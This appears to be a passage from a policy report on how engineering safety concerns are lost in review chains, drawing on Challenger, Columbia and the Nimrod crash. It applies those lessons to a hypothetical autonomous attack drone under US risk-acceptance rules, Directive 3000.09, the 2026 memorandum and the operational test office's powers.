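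Lund explained his change of mind to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company was unable to do so.

The data were inconclusive and did not change during the private discussion, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail even with perfect knowledge. Five of the six such joints on Challenger's boosters held, so a prediction that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about most of them.

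Seventeen years after the Challenger accident, the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit, and shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the images that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had again inverted the burden of proof.

After Thiokol changed its recommendation, the objection disappeared from the chain. At about 11.30 that night Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, two levels above him, to say that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea. He did not mention the seals. He later testified that his own level was responsible for the seal issue and had resolved it, and that project managers handled many problems without taking them to Aldrich. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard about the dispute but understood that everyone now agreed.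 According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, Lucas said the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell the officials in charge of the launch.

Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the countdown if he had known. That is easy to say after a disaster, but the Presidential Commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have launched that day.

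### A safety case that assumed the answer

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had most probably escaped into a bay beneath the fuselage and ignited on a very hot pipe. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

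The Nimrod's design had put fuel and hot pipes close together for decades. The safety case that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team drew up between 2001 and 2005 should have identified the danger. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the executive summary of an independent inquiry published in 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed the widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe this treat a safety case as paperwork to complete and have little reason to look for ways the aircraft might kill its crew.

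BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and later dealt with the outstanding risks itself, classifying the fire hazard as "tolerable".

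The ministry also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. QinetiQ never clarified its role, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the key handover meeting. According to Haddon-Cave, it then signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports. An official reading the file would have seen the contractor, the customer and an independent adviser apparently in agreement. But the adviser's independence amounted to little more than being a separate company, and its signature added no evidence because it rested entirely on what BAE Systems had said in meetings.

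Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, returned to the subject in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said that military safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them set out to argue that a system was safe and did not ask why it might not be. The ground engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base, who knew how it behaved in service, had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew there was one. He wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly, but he wanted the armed services to write their own and call them "risk cases".

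### Silence from below

Sometimes a warning never enters the review chain because the person who has it says nothing. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described an experiment in which students took a telephone message asking another volunteer to ring home for news. The students were more willing to reveal what kind of news it was when it was good than when it was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance the MUM effect. The students had not caused the bad news and had no job to lose by delivering it, so fear of punishment is not the only reason people keep quiet. The experiment cannot show how strong the effect is among engineers, who have a professional duty to speak and much more to lose.

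During Columbia's flight, members of the Mission Management Team felt pressure to stay silent unless the discussion reached their own speciality, and to be brief when it did. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the Debris Assessment Team, kept his concerns within local channels. Other engineers ran simulations after hours to find out whether the shuttle could land with a burst tyre. The board took this as a sign that they were reluctant to raise the question officially.

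At the end of the Challenger teleconference, Thiokol announced that it now supported the launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy later testified that anyone who wanted to express a view had been free to do so. That may well be true, but Boisjoly had already argued against the launch for hours. He accepted that his managers were entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide, and he saw no point in repeating himself. By morning, Lucas believed that Thiokol and Marshall had a unanimous position.

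### Four reviewers

Suppose a concern must pass through four reviewers before it reaches the official who decides, and each reviewer passes on 80% of serious concerns. If their mistakes are independent, only about 41% of serious concerns reach the official (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so most are lost. For 80% to reach the official, each reviewer would have to pass on nearly 95%.

Real reviewers' mistakes are correlated because the reviewers read the same summary, work to the same deadline and often have the same training. At the extreme, all four would stop the same 20% of concerns, and the other 80% would reach the top. More concerns would get through on the first attempt than if the mistakes were independent, but any concern in the reviewers' shared blind spot would fail every time. If the mistakes were independent, an evaluator would have about a 79% chance of getting a serious concern through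 in three attempts.

A case in between is more realistic. Suppose half of the serious concerns come with a convincing measurement, and each reviewer passes on 95% of those. The other half are like Boisjoly's, sound but impossible to quantify, and each reviewer passes on 65% of them. The average pass rate is still 80%. After four reviewers, 81% of the measured concerns survive, but only 18% of the others do.

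Correlation has the opposite effect if all four reviewers receive a concern and any one of them can take it to the top.

| Arrangement | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers in a chain, all must pass the concern on | 41% | 80% |
| Four separate routes, one is enough | 99.8% | 80% |

Separate reporting routes help only to the extent that the people on them think differently. In principle, Aldrich could have learned about the O-rings in several ways, including readiness reviews and the anomaly log. But the booster project supplied the information for both, and it did not think the erosion was a serious problem. NASA's safety organisation at the time of Columbia came close to the extreme case, in which the same person is on every route. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one official held four roles across the Johnson Space Center, the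 shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. For one pre-launch review, he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

### The view from the top

Senior officers can reasonably object to reviewers passing on every concern, because most concerns turn out to be minor and the officers cannot look into them all. By 2003 NASA was tracking 5,396 shuttle hazards. It classed 4,222 of them in its most critical categories and had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, which allowed the shuttle to fly with the hazard in place. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. Debris strikes had their own hazard report, but a manager would have had to pick it out from thousands of other entries.

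Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about British safety cases, which gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Contractors had an incentive to write long documents because length helped justify their invoices.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the two problems trade off. Suppose that evaluators raise 200 concerns a year, 10 of them serious, and that a senior officer has time to investigate 25. Each reviewer in the chain passes on 80% of the serious concerns and 30% of the minor ones. With no reviewers, the officer investigates 25 concerns at random and on average finds only one or two of the serious ones. With one reviewer, 65 concerns reach the officer, who finds about three serious ones. With two, about 23 arrive, including six serious ones, and the officer can investigate them all. With four, only five or six arrive, including four serious ones, and the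 officer uses less than a quarter of the available investigating time.

Some filtering helps, and the right amount depends on how well reviewers can tell serious concerns from minor ones. That was the difficulty in Mulloy's case. He was right that a programme manager cannot deal with every problem on every component. But the contractor had just advised against a launch and then reversed itself within an hour or so, over the objections of its own engineers. That can't have happened often, and Mulloy could have told Aldrich about it in a minute, during a telephone call they were already having.

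### Suppression and dilution

A review chain can dilute a concern until it disappears, without anyone intending this. It can happen when people shorten a briefing, reuse last year's assessment or assume that someone else has read the report. The result may look like suppression, but suppression requires someone to understand the concern and deliberately keep it from the person who ought to decide.

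Most of the failures at NASA look like dilution. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the agency's checks had eroded "slowly and unintentionally". Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the Ministry of Defence had a "cavalier approach to safety", and attributed the failings to structure, culture and procedure. He did find intent in one case, when BAE Systems kept quiet about the hazards it had left open. If he was right, that was suppression, and the customer made it easy by not reading the reports.

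Marshall is harder to classify. The Presidential Commission was troubled by a "propensity" among the centre's managers to contain serious problems and resolve them internally. But Mulloy openly told the commission that he still considered the seals a matter for his own level. He may have sincerely believed that the question was closed and not realised that he was withholding a warning.

A programme's next step should depend on whether a concern was hidden deliberately or lost unintentionally. Punishment may deter managers from hiding concerns, but it does not prevent someone from writing a misleading slide title by mistake. Reviewers who fear punishment for every omission also have good reason to forward everything, which would leave the senior officer with a list of 5,000 hazards again. An evaluator lower in the chain usually cannot tell whether a missing concern was hidden or lost by accident.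 The Columbia investigators had the engineers' e-mails, the slides and tapes of the meetings, so they could compare what the engineers had written with what the managers discussed.

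## Who must act on a safety concern in a US programme?

In an American weapons programme, the rating that engineers give a hazard largely decides which official must deal with it. Suppose the company with the image classifier builds it into a small, single-use attack drone. An operator marks out an area, and the drone searches it for military vehicles and dives on one without asking the operator again. The evaluator still worries about snow, but now the drone might attack a friendly truck, which is worse than missing an enemy one.

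The Pentagon's general standard on system safety and its directive on autonomy in weapons both apply to this drone. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. No new version had appeared publicly by 2 December, though one may exist.

### How engineers rate a hazard

System safety means identifying how a system could harm people, equipment or the environment, and reducing the danger before anyone is exposed to it. The Pentagon's standard practice for this is MIL-STD-882E, issued in May 2012. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) refers the armed services to that edition. The categories and signatures below come from the 2012 text, which the Pentagon may have since amended or replaced.

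Engineers first rate how severe a mishap could be. A death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more is catastrophic. Critical mishaps include permanent partial disabilities and losses of at least $1 million. Marginal ones cause somebody to miss a day's work or result in a loss of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. They then judge how likely the mishap is over the life of one item. The standard defines the probability levels in words, and an appendix adds example percentages. Severity and probability together determine the level of risk.

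| Probability over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

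An official must sign a risk acceptance before the programme exposes anyone to the hazard, in a test or in the field. The programme manager signs for low and medium risks. A serious risk requires the signature of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, or someone of similar rank. Only the component acquisition executive, the most senior buying official in an armed service, can accept a high risk.

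These titles are changing. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Army issued guidance on 1 October 2026 that puts a "portfolio acquisition executive" in charge of buying autonomous systems. An evaluator would need to find out who now has authority to accept each level of risk.

The standard also gives a role to the user representative, a command or agency that represents the people who will operate the system. During a test, it represents whoever is responsible for the people exposed to the risk. The user representative takes part throughout, must have equal standing to the official accepting the risk, and must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The programme manager can accept medium and low risks without that concurrence.

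This is the closest the standard comes to a veto from outside the programme. Users have a strong interest in their own safety, but they also want the equipment, and they usually learn about its hazards from the programme's own analysis. The three officials who sign all belong to the chain that buys the system, so none of their signatures amounts to an independent review.

### One failure in 500 trials

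Suppose the programme flies 500 trials, and in one of them the drone dives on an empty truck that stands in for a friendly one with soldiers aboard. In the field the soldiers would probably have died, so the hazard is catastrophic. The observed failure rate is 0.2%, but an estimate based on one failure is very uncertain, and an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

The interval covers all of the "occasional" range, part of "remote" and a little of "probable", which for a catastrophic hazard gives the same risk level as "occasional". If everyone agrees on "remote", the risk is serious and a program executive officer can accept it. If they agree on "occasional", the risk is high and the component acquisition executive decides whether to accept it.

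Both sides could defend their choice. The programme manager might say the true failure rate is 0.05% and the test was unlucky. At that rate, 500 trials would produce at least one failure about 22% of the time. The evaluator might say the true rate is 0.5% and the test was lucky. At that rate, 500 trials would produce no more than one failure about 29% of the time.

More trials could settle it, but bringing the top of the interval below 0.1% would take about 5,600 trials in total without a second failure, or more than 5,000 extra flights. Supporting a rating of "improbable" by testing alone would take more than three million flawless trials. Such a rating therefore has to rest mainly on engineering arguments, and it would let the programme manager accept a potentially fatal hazard on their own authority.

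The standard prefers numerical data where representative data exist, and the best single estimate, 0.2%, is in the "occasional" range. Calling the hazard "remote" assumes that the drone will fail less often than it has so far. But the standard's definitions do not settle what to do when the evidence fits two levels. A cautious programme could always use the top of the interval, but 500 trials without a failure would still leave the top at about 0.7%, so the hazard would go to the acquisition executive even after a perfect result. If every programme did this, the executive would soon have the kind of long hazard list that made NASA's waivers so hard to review.

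The calculation assumes that one trial represents an item's whole service life, which is reasonable for a drone that flies once. If the drone flew 100 missions, a 0.2% chance of failure on each would give it about an 18% chance of failing over its life, assuming the missions were independent. The interval would then run from about 0.5% to 67%, and every value in it would be high risk for a catastrophic hazard. It is therefore worth checking whether a percentage in a safety file refers to one flight or a lifetime.

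The calculation also depends on the trials resembling real use. If the programme flew all 500 in clear weather, the interval applies only to clear weather and gives no information about January, which was the evaluator's point.

### How much control the software has

According to the standard, engineers can seldom estimate the probability that software will fail, because past failures of other programs are a poor guide. They instead assign each software function to one of five control categories, based on how much it can do before something else can intervene.

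The top category is "autonomous" software, which controls hazardous hardware with no chance for anyone or anything to detect a fault and prevent the mishap. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to prevent the mishap. A lower category, "influential" software, only supplies information that a person uses to make a decision. The other two categories cover functions with redundant safeguards and functions with no effect on safety.

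Engineers combine the control category with severity to decide how much checking the software needs. If nobody can abort the drone's dive, its targeting function is autonomous and potentially catastrophic, so the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software's safety in depth. In the original product, where the same classifier labelled photographs for analysts, its function would probably count as influential. The programme could then skip analysing the design and code, even if a wrong label might contribute to a death.

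If the programme does not complete required checks on the drone, the standard treats the software's contribution as a high risk. The programme manager must then record a decision to fund the missing work or to seek acceptance of the high risk. This is probably the most useful rule in the standard for an evaluator, who need only show that some required work is missing, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the seals would fail. For the photograph-labelling version, missing work counts as a medium risk, which the programme manager can accept.

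The programme's own staff will often still have to decide whether safety testing that included no snow was deep enough. The required code analysis may also achieve little, because engineers could examine every line of the code around a learned model without learning how the model handles a snow-covered truck. A programme could complete all the listed tasks and learn almost nothing more about the hazard.

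The programme keeps a log of hazards, with their ratings, the measures taken against them and the risk acceptances. The standard's list of minimum contents does not include an evaluator's disagreement with a rating. An official reading the log might see a hazard rated "remote" and not learn that an evaluator had argued for "occasional".

### The senior review

Directive 3000.09 requires additional approvals for certain autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The attack drone fits this definition, so it needs the senior review unless an exemption applies.

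Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Three must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. A service cannot avoid the review by calling the drone a prototype, because the directive counts any release for operational use as fielding.

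All three officials must approve the drone, so any one of them can block it. Their approval is further removed from the programme than the risk acceptances under the safety standard, because neither the policy chief nor the Vice Chairman is responsible for delivering the drone. But all three answer to the defence secretary.

Before fielding, they must verify that testing has assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. They must also check that the programme can reprogram the weapon quickly and has a way to detect changes in the environment or incoming data that might cause failures. An evaluator with evidence about snow would have a good case under these requirements, if the evidence reached the people checking them. Under the directive, the services must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the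 mission, rather than to the lowest possible level, which would mean never firing.

The senior review does not cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment such as drones and missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way
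- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

These weapons still need testing and the ordinary approvals. The directive also requires the acquisition chief to ensure that programmes document any exemption they claim before formal development and again before fielding, so there should be a written record that somebody can challenge.

The directive does not cover unarmed systems or systems that are not weapons. The classifier that labels photographs for analysts would therefore need no senior review, although its mistakes could lead to the same strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole sequence from finding a target to hitting it as a weapon system. That would extend review to such classifiers, but it would also give three very busy officials many more systems to review.

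An approval covers later versions of a weapon unless they differ substantially in their algorithms, missions, targets, operating environments or expected enemy countermeasures. If the three officials had approved the drone for southern deserts and the Army wanted to use it in the Arctic, the case for a new review would be strong. It is less clear whether a move from summer to winter in the same region would require one.

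A working group advises on whether a weapon needs the review and what problems might come up. Its members represent the policy, acquisition and research chiefs, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the operational test office and several parts of the Joint Staff. A tester's doubts could reach the review through this group. But representatives of the services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies make the requests for early advice, and the directive gives an individual evaluator no right to put a question to the group.

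The directive does not require anyone to record technical dissent. A member of the working group may write down a disagreement, and a careful official may ask whether there was one. An official who does not ask could approve the drone without knowing that its testers had objected, as Aldrich let Challenger launch without knowing that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four senior officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. As the directive is worded, the separate requirement for rigorous testing would still apply, but the waiver would remove the review and its checklist, so the three officials would not have to look at the test results.

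### How the Pentagon has used the review

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes officials repeatedly declining to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming". Some secrecy is defensible because an enemy could use a list of reviewed weapons to work out what to prepare for. But outsiders cannot judge how often the review changes a design or stops a weapon, if it ever does.

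Congress is entitled to more information under three laws described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. Until the end of 2029, the secretary must also send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2026 also requires that Congress be told of any waiver. Congress could therefore learn that the Pentagon had waived a review, but the laws as described would not require anyone to tell it that an evaluator had objected.

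In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in an operational environment. That is mildly reassuring, because it suggests those teams had looked for risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

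The survey suggests that an evaluator who wanted advice on the guidelines might have trouble finding someone to ask. It cannot show that anyone broke the directive's rule on monitoring, because the survey is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026. It gives the Secretary of War (the administration's other title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year.

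The memorandum also rescinds both NSM-25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI*, NSM-25 required a framework for AI governance and risk management in national security. If an agency's independent reviews or reporting duties rested only on that framework, they lost their basis on 5 June. Directive 3000.09 has separate authority and stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it.

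In a memorandum, the White House ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget to produce a new governance policy with its own reporting requirements. The policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is "appropriate". The memorandum does not specify who must report what, or whether anyone outside a programme must review a disputed system, so the effect on evaluators depends largely on the new policy.

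NSPM-11 calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for rigorous testing. It repeatedly stresses the chain of command. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting certain obligations, but that phrase appears in a paragraph on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The paragraph on reliability and testing names nobody to hear an objection to the results, and no section gives an evaluator a route for technical dissent or requires an official to answer it.

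Command accountability has some value because a commander who expects to be blamed for a friendly-fire incident has a reason to ask hard questions beforehand. But the commander can act only on warnings they receive, and the shuttle launches showed how easily a warning can fail to reach the person in charge. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and correcting malfunctions, but the published text doesn't use the term again. The classified annex it orders may use it.

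The 90-day deadline for the directive and the governance policy fell on 3 September. Another deadline, on 3 October, covered standard test methods for national security AI, which the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit to two White House officials before any publication. Those methods may be classified, and the Pentagon does not always announce policy changes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that it revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without public disclosure. An evaluator should therefore ask the programme's lawyers which versions are in force rather than rely on what is online.

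The new targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas at present a human starts it. When asked about such changes, Pentagon officials say that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official says this position comes from Directive 3000.09. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop, and its senior review exists because some weapons will choose targets without further human input. An evaluator who relied on the official's account might think the drone was already illegal.

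### Delay as a risk

The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors kept fielding their own systems. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months. Rules that nobody can keep current may be a poor safeguard, and soldiers can die when working equipment reaches them late.

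Counter-drone weapons are the clearest case, because a base without them is exposed to attack while it waits for approval. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up their approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers will issue an interim or conditional approval while the longer paperwork continues.

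The memo also creates something very like a duty to answer. Every approval hurdle has a responsible owner, a deadline and an escalation route. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if an official has not replied within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's front office. These rules help people who want to use a weapon, but the summary includes no matching right to a signed reply for an evaluator who wants to delay one. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected version of the memo in November, so anyone using the memo should work from that text.

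The argument from counter-drone weapons is hard to apply to the attack drone. Directive 3000.09 already exempts many operator-supervised defences from the senior review, for much the same reason that Hegseth gives. A weapon that searches for vehicles is more likely to find friendly or civilian ones than a weapon that shoots down drones approaching a base. Delaying the attack drone has drawbacks too, but the summer and winter tests might take only a few months.

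Supporters of faster fielding also argue that units will quickly find out what works. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to create a command for autonomous warfare. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promise that "evidence will decide outcomes" and list competitions, exercises and combat performance as the evidence. Exercises in several climates could answer the evaluator's question better than a contractor's summer trial. Combat could also answer it, but the drone might hit a friendly truck first.

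Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, made the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could weaken the reviews and lead to friendly-fire incidents or civilian deaths, and he doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Ordinary accident statistics, such as a failure rate from 500 trials, would miss this risk because they don't account for an enemy trying to cause the failure.

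Gallego asked six questions, including what would prevent friendly fire, how the department was balancing speed against enemy manipulation, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June and had not yet received one when he spoke to NOTUS the week after writing. He objects to what an update might do, since NSPM-11 orders a new text but not shorter tests. He did not ask what happens when one of the Pentagon's own testers objects.

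Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official under Biden, told NOTUS that he was less worried about an update. He expects the military to insist on reliable weapons because it has to use them. That is a fair point about weapons that fail often, but it is less reassuring about a failure that occurs once in 500 flights, or only in snow, because users may not see it until they depend on the weapon.

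### What Congress might require

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027 that would put the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting a directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also set criteria for testing, require that human operators be able to intervene or end an attack, and create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

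A repository would let evaluators look up whether a similar drone had gone wrong before. But if programmes could decide what counted as an incident, it would have the same gap as NASA's records of foam strikes. An evaluator's warning about a failure that has not happened yet might not qualify.

Another part of the draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review. Testers inside the command might get their findings to operators sooner, but they would presumably report to the commander waiting for the weapons. The Pentagon is already planning a similar command. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability and says the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not legislate, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal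 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The Senate draft had not become law by mid-November. The two chambers still had to negotiate and pass the act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes its future as uncertain. The autonomy provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. Democrats won the Senate in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) places Reed in line to chair the committee from January 2027, so he could bring the provisions back if this year's act omits them.

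## What can the Pentagon's independent test office do?

The Pentagon has long had a problem with testers reporting to commanders who are waiting for the weapons. In 1971 Congress required it to start reporting the results of operational tests, which are trials in realistic conditions with ordinary troops. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon then told each armed service to put these tests under a command independent of the developers and the eventual users. But those commands reported to the service chiefs, whose services were buying the weapons.

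In 1983 Congress created the operational test office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them. The services' own test commands still run the trials. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers recall that the Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests.

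### The Bradley tests

The office's other main subject, live-fire testing, came out of an argument between the Army and Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer on the defence secretary's staff. In the mid-1980s Burton wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle, while it was loaded with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles as it would be in combat.

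The Army's ballistics laboratory preferred to begin with smaller tests and rely more on computer models. This approach had some merit, because a shot that blows up a loaded vehicle also destroys much of the evidence about what happened inside. But Burton was worried about what would happen when a warhead reached the fuel and ammunition, and testing that required a vehicle loaded with both.

Burton's memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), describes an attempt to post him to Alaska, which failed after members of Congress intervened. He retired in 1986. The Army eventually fired at loaded Bradleys, and later versions had more armour and an internal lining to catch fragments. The memoir is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but Congress largely adopted Burton's method.

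The live-fire law dates from October 1986 and is now section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. Before a major vehicle or weapon meant to protect its users can go beyond its first limited production, testers must fire at it with the munitions it is likely to face. The system must be "configured for combat", with all the fuel and explosives it would normally carry. The defence secretary can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the President can suspend the law in wartime.

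Burton did not work for the operational test office, and Congress added live-fire testing to the director's duties only in 1994. The live-fire law might not help with the attack drone in the earlier example. Nobody rides in the drone, so the rule on protecting users would not apply, and the rule on testing whether a munition destroys its target covers only missiles and large munitions programmes. Burton's complaint still applies to the drone's classifier, because a test on summer photographs leaves out what worries the evaluator, much as a test on an empty Bradley did.

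### What the director can see and say

The President appoints the director, who must be a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The President can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. Under section 139 of the U.S. Code, the director and staff are independent of every Pentagon official responsible for buying weapons.

The director may see any department records or data that the job requires and may send observers to any operational test. The director can also give views directly to the defence secretary or deputy secretary without anyone's approval. The original law had the director report personally to the secretary. Congress deleted that provision in 1993 and added the present right to communicate directly in 1994.

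The director must report to the defence secretary and Congress at the same time, by 31 January each year. The report must cover any departures from approved test plans and the concerns those departures raised. The armed services can comment on a draft, but the director can publish without any comments that are late.

Section 139 requires the director to make sure that the programme manager hears in good time of any safety concern that comes up during the operational testing of a major programme. It does not require the manager to respond.

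The provision does not cover concerns from developmental testing, the earlier trials that engineers use to improve a design. The director can advise on this testing but is not allowed to be responsible for it. That responsibility belongs to a different Pentagon office, which issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The provision therefore would not cover an evaluator who noticed the missing winter pictures during development. The director could still ask for the evaluator's letter, but somebody would have to tell the director's office that it existed.

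### What the office can delay

The director's strongest powers apply to major defence programmes, which are broadly the most expensive ones. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, operational testing of these programmes cannot begin until the director approves the test plan, including its funding, in writing. The contractor's employees cannot help conduct the test unless they will also support the system in combat. A study based only on computer models, simulations or design documents does not count as the required initial test.

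After the test, the director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the same text as the defence secretary, so nobody can soften it before it reaches Congress. The Pentagon cannot make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production (the limited first batches) until both have the report.

| Step in a major programme | Can the office hold it up? |
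|---|---|
| Starting operational tests | Yes, until the director approves the plan |
| Final decision on full-rate production | Yes, until the report reaches the secretary and Congress |
| Full-rate production after an unfavourable report | No |
| Low-rate production | No |
| Use in the field before testing is complete | No, but the director must then report as soon as practicable |

Suppose the attack drone is a major programme, and the Army submits a plan to hold its operational tests in July. The director could refuse to approve the plan until it included tests in snow. If the drone then attacked a friendly truck in the winter trials, the director could report that it was unsuitable for combat. The defence secretary could read the report, wait for Congress to receive it and still order full production the same day.

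The office can therefore delay a programme but not stop it. The director can insist on better evidence, but someone else decides whether to accept the risk. The director has no vote in the senior review of autonomous weapons, only a representative on the group that advises it. In theory, a director could block full production by never finishing a report, but the President could dismiss the director, and the Army could meanwhile use the drones it already had.

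Most of these rules do not automatically apply to smaller programmes, but section 139 lets the director designate a programme as major, which brings it under the rules on test plans and reports. A cheap drone with a new kind of software could qualify if the director thought it important enough. The director would need to be willing to use this power and have enough staff to do the resulting work.

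Weapons bought urgently can reach troops before operational testing is complete. According to a copy of section 3601 on the website CustomsMobile, the director then has access to field records to finish the evaluation, and the defence secretary decides when and how to provide that access.

### Pictures the developer has never seen

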